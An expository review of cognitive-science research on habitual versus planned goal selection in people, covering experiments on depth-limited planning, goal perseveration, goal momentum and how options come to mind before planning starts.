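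Suppose an action brings 2 points and leads to one last choice with a cached value of 5, but the person has just learned that this last choice is now worth only 1. With γ = 0.9, the action comes out as follows:

k = 1: 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5

k = 2: 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9

The person who looks one step ahead overvalues the action because the bad news lies just beyond the last step they simulate.

The usual two-step task is too short to reveal an intermediate depth of planning, so Keramati and colleagues added a step. Participants' first choice led to one of two middle screens, and their second led to one of four final places. Each choice led to its common outcome 70% of the time and its rare outcome 30% of the time. Only one place held a reward at any time, and the reward stayed there for about five trials before moving to another. A rare second move led to a place that was easier to reach from the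 other middle screen, so different ways of choosing produce different patterns of choices after a rewarded trial.

| First and second moves on the rewarded trial | Full planning | One step, then cached value | Cached action values, or habitual goal selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
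| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the final place that just gave a reward. A one-step planner instead aims for the middle screen that came before it, because the cached value of acting there has risen, and ignores how the second move turned out.

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds. In both groups, the best-fitting models combined full planning with the one-step method and had no purely cached component in the first choice. The hurried group gave more weight to the one-step method. Its choices after rewarded trials also suggested greater use of that method, but after unrewarded trials the groups' use of it did not differ reliably. People who relied more on the one-step method at the first choice also relied more on cached values at the second, where only one step remained to plan.

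These participants must have had some estimate of what lay beyond the middle screens, rather than simply cutting their plans short. Those screens offered no reward, so a person who looked one step ahead and then stopped would have valued both first choices at zero. Other research also suggests that people limit how far they look ahead, and *Approximate planning in spatial search* notes that more expert players of chess and Four in a Row search more deeply.

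Keramati and colleagues point out that habitual goal selection does not fit their data. A person who credits whichever goal they were aiming for should repeat the first choice after any reward, as in the last column. This is a limit on the proposal, though perhaps not a surprising one in this task. The reward usually stayed in the same place for several trials, so its latest location was by far the most useful thing to remember. In the four-action task, the winning state was equally easy to reach by any action, and people lost much less by crediting the wrong thing.

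Time pressure doesn't always put habit in control, either. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people press keys in response to targets within 600 milliseconds, over two days. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating 12-step order, which people learned mostly without noticing. Occasionally two targets appeared, and participants had to choose the one more likely to be rewarded. They used the learned sequence when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one. Dezfouli and Balleine had allowed for this kind of intervention, comparing it to stopping a movement at a signal. But if people can intervene this quickly, deliberate control can affect an open-loop sequence more than the restaurant example suggests.

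### One system that runs fast or slow

All these arrangements assume that habit and planning are different processes. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, argue that both come from one system, which cycles through its loop once or many times before the person acts.

Their model has four parts. The Proposer suggests a single plan that suits the current situation and goal. The Predictor estimates the plan's results, and the Actor accepts or rejects it. If the Actor rejects the plan, the Proposer offers another. The Critic compares the actual result with the expected one and supplies the signal the Actor learns from.

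O'Reilly and colleagues simulated this with ten situations and four goals. At first the proposals were close to random, and the model had to go through many before accepting one. With training, the first proposal was more often right, so the model acted sooner. Its behaviour became more habit-like without a second system taking over, though it also did worse in situations the training had not covered. The researchers think a full habit also skips the prediction, with the Actor approving the first proposal almost automatically. Their simulation always made the prediction, so it did not test this idea.

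In this view, an outer loop settles goals and how much to deliberate, inner loops settle the details, and similar circuits do both jobs. Neither the choice of goals nor the choice of means is reserved for habit, and the system can pick a goal quickly and then plan slowly, or do the reverse. O'Reilly and colleagues find Cushman and Morris's proposal much closer to their own than models in which a separate arbiter chooses between habit and planning. The Proposer also resembles a filter that uses past value to decide which options come to mind. Because the system is so adaptable, it could produce almost any mixture of habit and planning, which makes the view difficult to refute from people's choices alone.

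### Telling the arrangements apart

The green trials in the four-action task already distinguish habitual goal selection from two of its rivals. After a win on green, a sequence that began with action 1 does not help someone choose between actions 3 and 4. A person who plans one step and then uses cached values has no more reason to prefer action 3 than a full planner does.

A second test would change the value of the goal and the route to it separately. For example, a woman drives to the gym every evening, and her doctor tells her that exercise will harm her knee for the next month. If she selects goals by cached value, she will still set out, because she has not yet had a bad workout to lower that value. If she plans her goals and reaches them by habitual sequences, she will stay at home. In another case, her knee is fine but she hears that a street on her usual route is closed. She will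 plan a way round it if she selects goals by habit and plans the means, but she may well make her usual turn if she follows a habitual sequence.

Someone who plans until habit will allow for a closed street or a painful workout only if it falls within the steps she simulates. More time to think should let her simulate further ahead. O'Reilly and colleagues would also expect more time to help, but for a different reason. The gym would still come to mind first, and she would then have a chance to reject it. If cached values alone determine the goal, an extra minute before she leaves should make no difference.

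The case of the knee also bears on an objection from Balleine and Dezfouli, who say that Cushman and Morris have their scheme backwards. They argue that a habit aims at a movement, whereas trying to bring about a state of the world is goal-directed. They would therefore place habitual goal selection inside the goal-directed system, where a familiar cue affects which action a person selects, and would not call it a habit. The dispute is partly over the word "habit". But by their own definition, goal-directed action responds to a change in the value of its outcome, so they would have trouble explaining why a woman sets out for the gym despite her doctor's news.

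One person could use all these methods in the same evening, because they apply to different parts of it. She might choose exercise by its cached value, plan the first two turns of a detour, trust her general sense that the roads beyond are quick, and change gear in a single practised motion. Morris and Cushman's participants combined planned sequences with some form of cached value, and Keramati and colleagues' participants mixed two depths of planning. To test whether the same people also select goals habitually, an experimenter could add a third and fourth key to Morris and Cushman's second experiment that lead to the same screens as the first two, and see whether the effect of points on red carries over to the new keys.

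## Three experiments on whether earlier goals persist

In the four-action task, a reward changes which goal people choose on the next trial, a few seconds later. But the woman who sets out for the gym despite her doctor's warning is still pursuing a goal after the reason for it has gone. If people choose goals by cached value, they should remain somewhat inclined to choose a well-rewarded goal after the rewards stop. They might also remain inclined to choose it after being told to pursue a different goal, or after another goal becomes easier to reach. Researchers have tested all three cases.

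### A rule that used to pay

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, asked whether reward could turn a rule into a goal habit, a learned tendency to select a certain goal in a certain context. On each trial, their 86 participants watched a field of small moving shapes for two seconds. The shapes were mostly pink or mostly green, and mostly circles or mostly crosses, and more of them moved up than down or the reverse. A polygon in the middle told participants whether to judge colour, shape or direction. They answered with the same two keys under every rule, so one key might mean "green" on one trial and "up" on the next. All three features were present on every trial, and none predicted a key or a reward. Participants therefore could not have become better at one rule by linking a particular picture to a particular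 key press.

For each participant, the researchers picked one rule at random and rewarded correct answers on it 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the other two rules. They did not tell participants which rule was rewarded more often. After six blocks of 96 trials, participants took a six-minute break and then did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

While rewards were available, people were more accurate on the well-paid rule (an odds ratio of 1.19) and 0.4% faster. After rewards ended, the odds ratio was still 1.15, and responses were 1.7% faster. These effects are small. With an odds ratio of 1.15, someone who gets 74% right on the other rules would get about 77% right on the well-paid one. With responses 1.7% faster, one that would have taken one second takes 983 milliseconds.

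Ballard and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to work out what reward had changed. In this kind of model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. If a is the distance between the two thresholds, and v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer, the simplest version gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

A higher drift rate, v, makes people both faster and more accurate. With a = 2, for instance, raising v from 0.52 to 0.59 increases accuracy from 74% to 76.5%. A higher a makes people more accurate but slower, because they wait for more evidence. The model also includes a short delay before evidence starts to build up, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of how long it takes to select a rule.

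The drift rate was higher for the well-paid rule both during and after the rewards, but the delay was shorter for that rule only afterwards. Participants also waited for more evidence on the well-paid rule while accuracy earned money, but showed no sign of this once it no longer did. Unlike the lasting rise in drift rate, this extra caution looks like a deliberate adjustment to the pay.

Two findings count against the explanation that people got better at seeing, say, motion because they had been paid to look for it. The researchers had trained everyone on all three rules in a two-hour session on an earlier day, and people did not improve faster on the well-paid rule during the reward phase. It is less clear whether the reward became attached to the rule or to the polygon that stood for it. Each polygon stood for the same rule throughout, so seeing a triangle that had been linked to high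 pay might make people try harder, whichever rule it stood for. Ballard and colleagues accept this possibility. Giving the rules new polygons after the rewards ended would help to test it, because a value attached to the rule should persist after the change.

### Is it a habit if people can drop it?

Ballard and colleagues also expected a goal habit to make people less flexible. Only two of the three rules appeared in each run of 16 trials, so a low-reward rule alternated sometimes with the high-reward rule and sometimes with the other low-reward rule. Alternating with the high-reward rule did not reduce accuracy on a low-reward rule, either during the reward phase or afterwards. It slowed responses by about 1.5% during the reward phase, but not afterwards. During the reward phase, people were 2.5% faster at switching to the high-reward rule than at switching between the other two. They were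 not reliably slower at switching away from it.

Judged by outcome devaluation, this result is ambiguous. The advantage remained after the rewards had stopped and participants knew it, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for a devalued reward. But the rat's pressing no longer serves a purpose, while a participant who judges colour well when the polygon signals colour is doing the task correctly. The advantage could equally be a skill. A retired proofreader, for example, may still spot misprints but be able to read for pleasure.

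Cushman and Morris's proposal also implies that raising the value of one goal makes people less likely to choose the others, because the probabilities of the available goals add up to one under the softmax rule. If three goals each have a cached value of 0.5 and one rises to 0.6, then with β = 5 the chance of choosing it goes from 0.33 to 0.45, and the chance of choosing each of the others falls to 0.27. A habit of this kind therefore always involves some inflexibility when a person is free to choose. Ballard's participants were not free to choose, because the polygon told them which rule to follow. The experiment is good evidence that people carry out a previously rewarded goal better, and it suggests that they take it up faster, but it doesn't show that they would choose it freely.

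It also doesn't show that goal habits leave people fully flexible. The researchers say their comparison between competing and non-competing rules may have been too weak to detect a small effect. They also cite work by Hardwick and others, in which four days of training produced a habit that appeared only when people had to respond within a few hundred milliseconds. Ballard's participants had two seconds, ample time to hold back a first impulse.

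A rule like "judge the colour" may also not resemble the goals people have in daily life. *Continuous goal representations* notes that research on cognitive control treats a goal as something that directs attention to relevant information, while social psychologists often mean a desired end state with means attached, such as watering a plant with the can from the kitchen. The colour rule is a goal in the attentional sense, but there is only one way to follow it, whereas a person who wants exercise has to work out whether to swim, run or lift weights. Ballard's experiment therefore doesn't test the planning half of the proposal.

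### Acting on the other goal

In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) studied goal perseveration, which means acting on an earlier goal after a different one has been set. Their 192 online participants chose between two abstract pictures on each of 160 trials. Either picture could reveal a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials the goal was to find gold circles. Revealing one earned a point, and black circles did not matter. On the other trials the goal was to avoid black circles. Revealing one lost a point, and gold circles were worth nothing. The goal changed from one trial to the next about 42% of the time.

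The chance of finding each circle behind each picture drifted between 20% and 80%, so participants had to keep learning. After every choice they also saw what the other picture would have revealed, which removed any reason to choose a picture just to see what was behind it.

A planner values a picture by P(gold) when the goal is to find gold, and by −P(black) when the goal is to avoid black. A person who perseverates, in the model by Sharp and colleagues, has learned the same chances but pursues both goals all the time:

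Q = w_gold × P(gold) − w_black × P(black)

The weights w set how strongly each goal affects the choice. Suppose the goal is to find gold. The left picture has a 70% chance of gold and a 60% chance of black, and the right picture has 50% and 30%. A planner takes the left picture because it has the higher chance of gold. With both weights at 1, the perseverating person scores the left picture at 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and the right at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This person therefore takes the right picture, accepting a lower chance of gold to avoid a harmless black circle.

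A model-free learner makes a different mistake. It stores the points each picture has earned, so it responds to a black circle only if that circle took away a point when it appeared. The table shows the effect of a black circle that appeared behind the chosen picture on the last trial.

| Last goal, then present goal | Planning | Model-free control | Goal perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid black, then avoid black | Avoid that picture | Avoid it | Avoid it |
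| Avoid black, then find gold | No effect | Avoid it | Avoid it |
| Find gold, then avoid black | Avoid it | No effect | Avoid it |
| Find gold, then find gold | No effect | No effect | Avoid it |

Sharp and colleagues first looked at trials on which the goal had just changed. Black circles made people less likely to choose a picture whatever the goal was (an effect of 0.33, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.45). The matching effect for gold was only a trend (0.11, with an interval that just included zero). People relied on planning much more when looking for gold than when avoiding black.

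The researchers then fitted models to all the choices and compared them by a score that penalises extra parameters. Adding planning to a model that only repeated the last action improved the score by about 3,900 points. Adding model-free control later improved it by about 900, and adding perseveration on top of both improved it by about 240. Perseveration therefore had a real but fairly small influence on people's choices.

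### Forgetting and the price of perseverating

Participants are unlikely to have made these errors because they forgot which goal to pursue, since the screen displayed the value of each circle for as long as they were deciding. Sharp and colleagues also fitted a forgetting model, in which the current goal is replaced by the opposite one on some trials. The rate of forgetting could differ between the two goals, so the model could in principle produce more errors in one direction. It fitted worse than the model with perseveration.

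The two models make different predictions because a forgetful planner pursues one goal at a time. On trials when forgetful planners remember that the goal is to find gold, they ignore black circles, no matter how much the pictures differ in black. A person who perseverates considers both colors on every trial, so a large enough difference in black always outweighs a small difference in gold.

Another possibility is that people have no goal in mind and avoid a picture that has revealed a black circle because black circles have come to seem bad in themselves. The researchers also tested a version in which the model-free system treats every black circle as a lost point and every gold circle as a gain, whatever the instruction. This version fitted worse too. They still think black circles may catch people's attention involuntarily, which the experiment cannot exclude.

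In simulations, a planner earned about 40% more than an agent that always perseverated on both goals. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the differences between the pictures in gold and in black are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, an agent that adds the two differences keeps 1/√2, or 71%, of what a planner gains over guessing, so the planner gains 1.41 times as much. The agent does this well because the irrelevant circle favours the right picture half the time. When it favours the wrong one, it changes the choice only if the relevant difference is the smaller of the two, so the wrong choice loses less on average.

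People also perseverated mostly on avoiding black, which took even less effort. A simulated agent that did only this avoided as many losses as a full planner. It found less gold, but it never had to stop attending to black circles and start again a trial or two later. For this reason, Sharp and colleagues consider perseveration a sensible way to save effort. They also found that people who worry a lot perseverated more on avoiding black, but this link is tentative, with a p-value of 0.04 that rises to 0.08 under a stricter correction.

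None of this requires a cached value for a goal. A person who perseverates needs to know only the chances of each circle, which a planner has to learn anyway. Cached values would also predict the wrong asymmetry. Participants gained one point or none when looking for gold, and lost one point or none when avoiding black. A stored average of points would therefore make gold the more valuable goal and the harder one to give up, but participants had more trouble giving up the goal of avoiding black. People may count each avoided loss as a reward, which would change the prediction, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do.

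### The fullest suit

Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) let people choose their own goals. Players collected tokens in three suits: cats, hats and cars. Seven tokens completed a suit and earned 10 points, while an unfinished suit earned nothing. On each round, players picked one of three cards, one for each suit, and received either a token of that suit or nothing. Each suit had two cards, and the game varied which one appeared and where, so a player who wanted cats could not just repeat a movement or pick the same card every time.

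The game ran in blocks of 30 rounds, and in each block one suit was easier to collect than the others. In an "80–20" block, for example, cards for the easy suit gave a token 80% of the time, and cards for the other two suits did so 20% of the time. In the next block, a different suit was easy. Players knew that the chances changed with each block, but had to find out which suit was easy.

A player might have five cats and two hats when cats fall to 20% and hats rise to 80%. On average, collecting two more cats will take 10 rounds, and collecting five more hats will take 6.25. Completing the hats is now quicker, although the cats look nearly done.

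To judge what players ought to do, Aenugu and O'Doherty built a prospective agent that values a suit by how soon it can complete it. If M is the chance of a token, s is the number of tokens so far, and γ discounts later rewards, then

Q(s) = MγQ(s + 1) + (1 − M)γQ(s)

The first term covers getting a token and the second covers not getting one. If the agent looks ahead without limit (the researchers stopped it after 20 steps) and a complete suit is worth 1, this works out for a suit n tokens short as

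Q = [Mγ / (1 − (1 − M)γ)]ⁿ

With γ = 0.95, the value is 0.79² = 0.63 for the cats and 0.94⁵ = 0.73 for the hats, so the agent switches to hats. With six cats instead of five, the cats would be worth 0.79, and the agent would finish them first. So some preference for a nearly full suit is reasonable.

The researchers call this agent optimal in the sense that they tuned it to complete as many suits as possible. It aims to complete the next suit rather than maximize the total for the whole game, but this makes little difference. A simpler agent that found the easy suit and stuck with it did about as well, because players kept their tokens from block to block and every token was one of the seven needed to complete some suit.

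In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 players, people completed fewer suits than the agent, especially in the 80–20 blocks, where switching was most worthwhile. The fullest suit differed from the agent's choice on about 40% of rounds. On those rounds, players went for the fullest suit more often than for the agent's choice in every type of block, and they were also less inclined to leave it. In the first experiment, players only narrowly beat an agent that always pursued the fullest suit, and in the second they did not reliably beat it.

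Players might have stuck with the fullest suit partly because they did not realise how much easier another suit had become. In a third experiment, the researchers told 67 people the type of each block as it began, but not which suit was easy. These players did better than those in the first experiment but still favoured the fullest suit too much.

### Momentum

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this by borrowing an idea from physics, where a heavy or fast object is hard to stop. A goal's momentum is the progress a person has made toward it multiplied by the speed of that progress. In their model, the value of a suit is

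Q = vm + b

Here m is the fraction of the suit that is complete, v is a learned estimate of speed, and b is a baseline that keeps a suit from being worthless when it is empty. After each round, the player compares the suit's new value with its old one and adjusts both v and b:

δ = γQ_new − Q_old

v ← v + αδm

b ← b + αδ

A round without a token leaves m unchanged, so δ is negative and the value falls slightly. Suppose v = 0.5 and b = 0.1 for both suits. The five cats then have a value of 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.1 = 0.46 and the two hats a value of 0.24. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.4, one unsuccessful round lowers the value of the cats only to 0.44. A player who chose strictly by these values would switch to hats only after 21 unsuccessful rounds in a row, and would almost always finish the cats first. With the same learning rate, the prospective agent's estimate of the chance of a cat would fall from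 80% to 29% after two unsuccessful rounds.

The delay comes from learning v slowly, not from multiplying progress by speed. If the player used the true chances as speeds, the momentum would be 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the cats and 2/7 × 0.8 = 0.23 for the hats, so the player would switch to hats, as the prospective agent does. Like the journalist whose interviews are no longer productive, the player goes wrong by relying on an outdated estimate.

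The momentum model fitted players' choices better than several other models, including the prospective agent with poor learning and a blend of that agent with one that always prefers the fullest suit. It also fitted better than a model that looks for the easy suit and sticks with it for 72% of players in the first experiment, but for only 58% of those who knew the type of block. The other 42% of that group completed more suits.

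The prospective and blended models also reproduced the main patterns of choice fairly well, so good fits alone could not decide between the models. In a fourth experiment, with 39 people, completing a suit took four tokens for cats, six for hats and eight for cars. The prospective model uses the number of tokens left, while the momentum model uses the fraction complete. Someone with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but has completed 50% of the cat suit and 75% of the car suit. When fitted to people's choices, the prospective model showed a general preference for cats, the shortest suit. Neither the players nor the momentum model showed this preference, but the momentum model missed a tendency to neglect hats in some blocks.

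The model also makes an odd prediction for longer goals. If b is ignored, a step forward raises v only while m is less than γ/(1 − γ) times the size of one step, which is 19 steps when γ = 0.95. A person working toward a goal of 100 steps would therefore lower their estimate of speed with every success after the twentieth. Aenugu and O'Doherty connect this with the familiar idea that each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. The experiments cannot test whether people lose heart this way during a long project, because a suit has only seven tokens and never reaches the limit.

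In further simulations where the chances drifted gradually, an agent that used momentum did nearly as well as the prospective agent, with much less calculation. It fell behind when the chances changed abruptly, as they did in the game people played.

### Why sunk costs are not enough

A person commits the sunk-cost fallacy by carrying on with something because they have already put resources into it that they cannot recover. Favouring the fullest suit resembles this fallacy, even though the rules of the game removed the usual motive for it. Players who left a suit kept all its tokens, could return whenever they liked, and faced no penalty for switching. Only tokens left over at the end of the game were wasted. Players also often went back to the fullest suit after leaving it, so a simple reluctance to switch does not explain their behaviour either.

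The researchers also gave every model a term that grows each time a player chooses a suit and shrinks each time the player chooses another, whether or not tokens arrive. This term follows the same rule as repetition strength. Momentum still improved the fit, so repetition without value does not account for the whole bias. Aenugu and O'Doherty claim that sunk costs and switching costs are insufficient to explain the bias, but they do not rule out that these costs played a part.

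Momentum cannot explain all persistence either, because it depends on progress. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, describe a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stay with their choice when they saw the costs, although they had not yet invested anything in it. They had made no progress, so something other than momentum must have kept them to their choice. It might have been a cost of switching or a tendency to repeat an earlier choice, both of which Aenugu and O'Doherty include in their models alongside momentum.

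### What each kind of persistence requires

| Experiment | Who set the goal | What persisted | What the person must have stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballard and colleagues | The experimenter, with a polygon | Better performance on one rule after rewards ended | Some trace of past reward, on the rule or on its polygon |
| Sharp and colleagues | The experimenter, with a message on screen | The influence of a goal that did not apply | The chances of each circle |
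| Aenugu and O'Doherty | The participant | Pursuit of the fullest suit after it became hard to complete | A slowly changing estimate of speed, used together with visible progress |

Only Aenugu and O'Doherty measured the free choice of a goal, so their result bears most directly on habitual goal selection. They also asked players every third round which suit they were pursuing. The next card matched the answer between 73% and 80% of the time, so a player's goal and action were related but not identical. For example, a player might try a card for hats while still intending to finish the cat suit.

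Momentum is similar, but not identical, to the cached value that Cushman and Morris describe. Both are quick to use and slow to correct, and neither involves predicting what will happen. But a cached value for "collect cats" would be the average of the points that cats had earned, whether the player had one cat or six. Momentum depends on the current state of the suit, and the player updates it as the suit progresses, without waiting for points. Aenugu and O'Doherty tested a simple learner that averages the tokens from each suit, and it captured neither the preference for progress nor the way that preference grew with the gap between suits.

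Ballard's result requires a lasting effect of reward, which a cached value for the rule would provide, but the result concerns performance, not choice. Sharp's result concerns choice, but the goal that persisted had never earned anything. The three findings are therefore not examples of a single goal habit appearing in different tasks. People can persist with a goal for several reasons, any of which could explain why someone keeps going to the gym.

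### Persistence without a stored value

A later paper, *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*, proposes that a new goal changes how a person represents the same surroundings, and that this change takes computation. For example, a cook who switches from lasagne to curry has to see the contents of the kitchen differently. On this view, people keep a goal partly to avoid that work, even without a record of how rewarding the goal has been. Holton and colleagues doubt that this fully explains persistence, because people readily change how they pursue a goal. If the usual shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive across town for some without considering another recipe.

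Aenugu's *Goals as dynamical attractors* attributes switching costs to commitment itself. In this model, activity that represents one goal strengthens itself and suppresses activity for the others, so the system settles into a stable state. A slower signal, which includes momentum, makes that state more or less stable. Switching costs arise because the system has to be pushed out of its current state, so the model needs no separate penalty for changing goals.

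*Building Agency*, Aenugu's (2027) Caltech dissertation (defence date May 2026), extends momentum to goals that contain subgoals. People playing a new game persisted with both goals and subgoals, and momentum accounted for the pattern at each level. *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (Aenugu, 2026) describes a brain-imaging version with 29 people. The momentum of the main goal was related to activity in medial frontal, parietal and striatal regions, and the momentum of subgoals to activity in the frontal pole. Differences in these signals predicted how readily people switched. The sample is small and a correlation cannot show that momentum causes persistence, but the result suggests that momentum is more than a summary of people's choices.

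Holton and colleagues report a finding that is harder to explain by cached values. People worked step by step toward a goal they had chosen while receiving news about the worth of that goal and of the alternatives. Over time they paid less attention to good news about the alternatives but kept responding to bad news about their own goal. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. A person who relied on an old cached value should have been slow to react to the bad news as well. These people seem to have persisted because they had stopped looking at anything else. The woman on her way to the gym might, if she is like them, turn back when she hears about her knee, yet drive past a poster for a free concert without considering it.

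## How candidate options come to mind before planning starts

The woman cannot choose the free concert over the gym if she never thinks of it. In everyday decisions, people often overlook many more options. Someone deciding what to eat tonight could choose among thousands of dishes, but will think of perhaps three or four and pick one of them. The few options that come to mind and that the person then evaluates are called the consideration set.

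*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) proposes that options come to mind according to their cached value, and that people then choose among them by planning. Someone who has often enjoyed steak has a high cached value for it, so steak comes to mind. If tonight's guest is a vegetarian, they rule it out when they plan the meal. The researchers simulated this process to see when it would work well, then looked for it in nine experiments with 3,972 people.

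### Forty-one quick choices or one careful one

The simulated agent has 1,000 options and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, evaluating one option in the present situation takes 1 unit, and acting takes 25. An agent that evaluates K options before each choice can therefore make 1,025 / (K + 25) choices. It can make one perfect choice by evaluating all 1,000 options, or 41 choices by skipping evaluation and acting on the highest cached value.

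How well a compromise does depends on how closely the cached values match the present ones. Morris and colleagues drew both from normal distributions and varied the correlation between them. For a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives these totals, with value measured in standard deviations above the average option:

| Method | Choices made | Average value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
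| Act on the highest cached value | 41 | 1.6 | 66 |
| Evaluate the five highest cached values | 34 | 2.4 | 83 |
| Evaluate five options at random | 34 | 1.2 | 40 |
| Evaluate all 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |

The agent makes seven fewer choices if it evaluates five options, but the remaining choices are about 50% better. In the simulations, the best consideration sets held between 2 and 12 options whenever the correlation was imperfect. When the correlation was perfect, evaluation wasted time, so pure habit did best.

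Pure habit also did best when each action took 5 units instead of 25 and the correlation stayed at 0.5. The agent then made about 200 choices without evaluating any options. When there were only 20 options and each action took 100 units, evaluating all of them did nearly as well as using a short list.

The simulation assumes that lookups take no time, which is generous. If each one took a tenth of a unit, scanning 1,000 options would take 100 units, four times as long as acting. The argument therefore holds only if memory can bring up high-value options without checking every option, and the simulation doesn't show how it could.

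### Dinner after dental surgery

To test the idea on people, the researchers needed a situation where the foods people usually like would be unsuitable. In Study 1, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each food and how well it suited the situation. The analysis covered 185 people.

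Ratings of general liking and suitability were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Liking predicted which foods came to mind (a standardised coefficient, β, of 0.47) far better than suitability did (0.16). Suitability was the better predictor of the final choice. Of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint of the suitability scale and only 3% were below it. Once a food had come to mind, being well liked did not detectably raise its chance of being chosen.

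In Study 2, 90 people chose a dinner for a friend with similar restrictions, knowing they would not eat any of it. The foods that came to mind were still mostly ones they liked themselves (0.57, against 0.17 for suitability), even though their own tastes should not have mattered much.

Nobody knows which foods the participants in these studies failed to think of, so Morris and colleagues had to assume that a person likes about as many foods as they dislike. If people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, which seems plausible since few of us learn to cook food we hate, then picking dishes from memory at random would also produce a list of mostly liked foods.

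### Months that earned points

The later studies closed this gap by using options everyone knows, the twelve months of the year. In Study 4, each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random for each participant. Participants made 132 choices between pairs of months and saw what both were worth each time. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and later letters earned more money. The researchers told them that the earlier points were irrelevant to this task. Finally, participants went through the months one by one and said whether each had come to mind.

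Months that had earned more points were more likely to come to mind (β = 0.23). The effect was modest, as a month with a 50% chance of coming to mind when worth 1 point would have an estimated 59% chance if worth 12. It also appeared in a preregistered replication and a further experiment. Among the months that came to mind, the position of the third letter strongly influenced which one a participant named, but points had no detectable influence.

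Points might matter only because participants had chosen the valuable months more often, which extends the dispute about value and repetition to thoughts. In the dinner task, 105 people also reported how often they ate each food, and liking predicted what came to mind better than frequency did (0.34 against 0.12). In Study 6, the researchers gave six months the same value but paired them so that people chose some about 13 times and others about 6. The often-chosen months were not reliably more likely to come to mind. Nebe and colleagues, using a similar design with shapes, had found that frequency did strengthen people's later choices. The two results are compatible if repetition affects what people do more than what they think of, but the estimate for months is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Its interval extends to 0.35, which is higher than the estimate for value in the same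 study (0.28).

High-value months might also come to mind because they stand out. The very worst months came to mind slightly more often than the middling ones, which suggests that extremes are memorable. In Study 7, with 1,787 people, months either earned or lost points. If cached value determines what comes to mind, a month that loses 1 point should come to mind more readily than one that loses 12. Among gains, higher-value months came to mind more often, as usual, but value had no detectable effect among losses. Morris and colleagues suggest that the effects of high value and large numbers may have cancelled out, or that only values learned from gains affect what comes to mind. Either way, the evidence for an effect of cached value is limited to options that produced gains.

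In Study 8, Morris and colleagues asked participants to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. Those looking for the worst dinner reported thinking of foods they liked over six times as often as those looking for the best dinner reported thinking of foods they disliked. If value were just another feature to search by, people should have been able to reverse the search, the way a car buyer can search for cars under $20,000 as easily as for cars over $20,000. A version that used months instead of dinners gave a similar result overall, but the larger of its two batches of participants showed no significant effect on its own, and the researchers call it preliminary.

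### Asking people what they thought of

All nine experiments rely on people reporting, after they decided, what had crossed their minds. The researchers preferred this to having people think aloud because thinking aloud might have changed how people decided. The researchers checked the method in a pilot with 599 people, who had between 5 and 25 seconds to choose a dinner. People listed 3.7 foods on average, and the number rose by about a third of a food for every extra ten seconds.

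The pilot shows that the reports vary sensibly with time, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. A person may think of six foods and remember only the four that appealed. Liking would then affect what people report rather than what they think of, which could also produce the result with the worst dinner. In the months experiments, participants only had to answer yes or no, which makes remembering easier. But they may say yes to a month just because it feels familiar after recently earning them 12 points.

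People's final answers provide a check that doesn't rely on their memory. May is the best answer to the question about third letters, so if a high value really brings a month to mind, people for whom May happened to be worth 12 points should name it more often than people for whom it was worth 1. A bias that affects only people's reports of what came to mind could not cause that difference.

### Rejecting an option and never having it

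In habitual goal selection, the cached value determines which goal a person pursues, whereas here it determines only which options the person evaluates. The woman whose doctor has warned her about her knee would still think of exercise at six o'clock, but she would weigh it against the other options that came to mind and reject it. More time would also help her, because people who have longer to decide report more options.

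An agent cannot choose an option that never comes to mind, however good it is. If there are 1,000 options, their past and current values correlate at 0.5, and five come to mind, the best option is among those five only about one time in seven. The agent still gets about three quarters of the best possible value on average, because the five usually include a decent option. Losses are largest in unusual situations, where the best option has rarely been good before. The agent would not notice such a loss, because it would have no memory of passing up a better option.

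Morris and colleagues point out that an agent with only one option in its consideration set is acting on habit. Habitual goal selection can likewise be seen as the case where only one goal comes to mind. For consideration sets to explain the effect of green in the four-action task, people must have evaluated only one colour on at least some trials, even though the task had just two.

The researchers also suggest that many apparently habitual actions are deliberate choices from a list that habit has narrowed. The traveller who heads for a gym in a strange city may have checked that exercise was a good idea that evening without ever comparing it with the museum. News like the doctor's warning would distinguish this from habitual goal selection.

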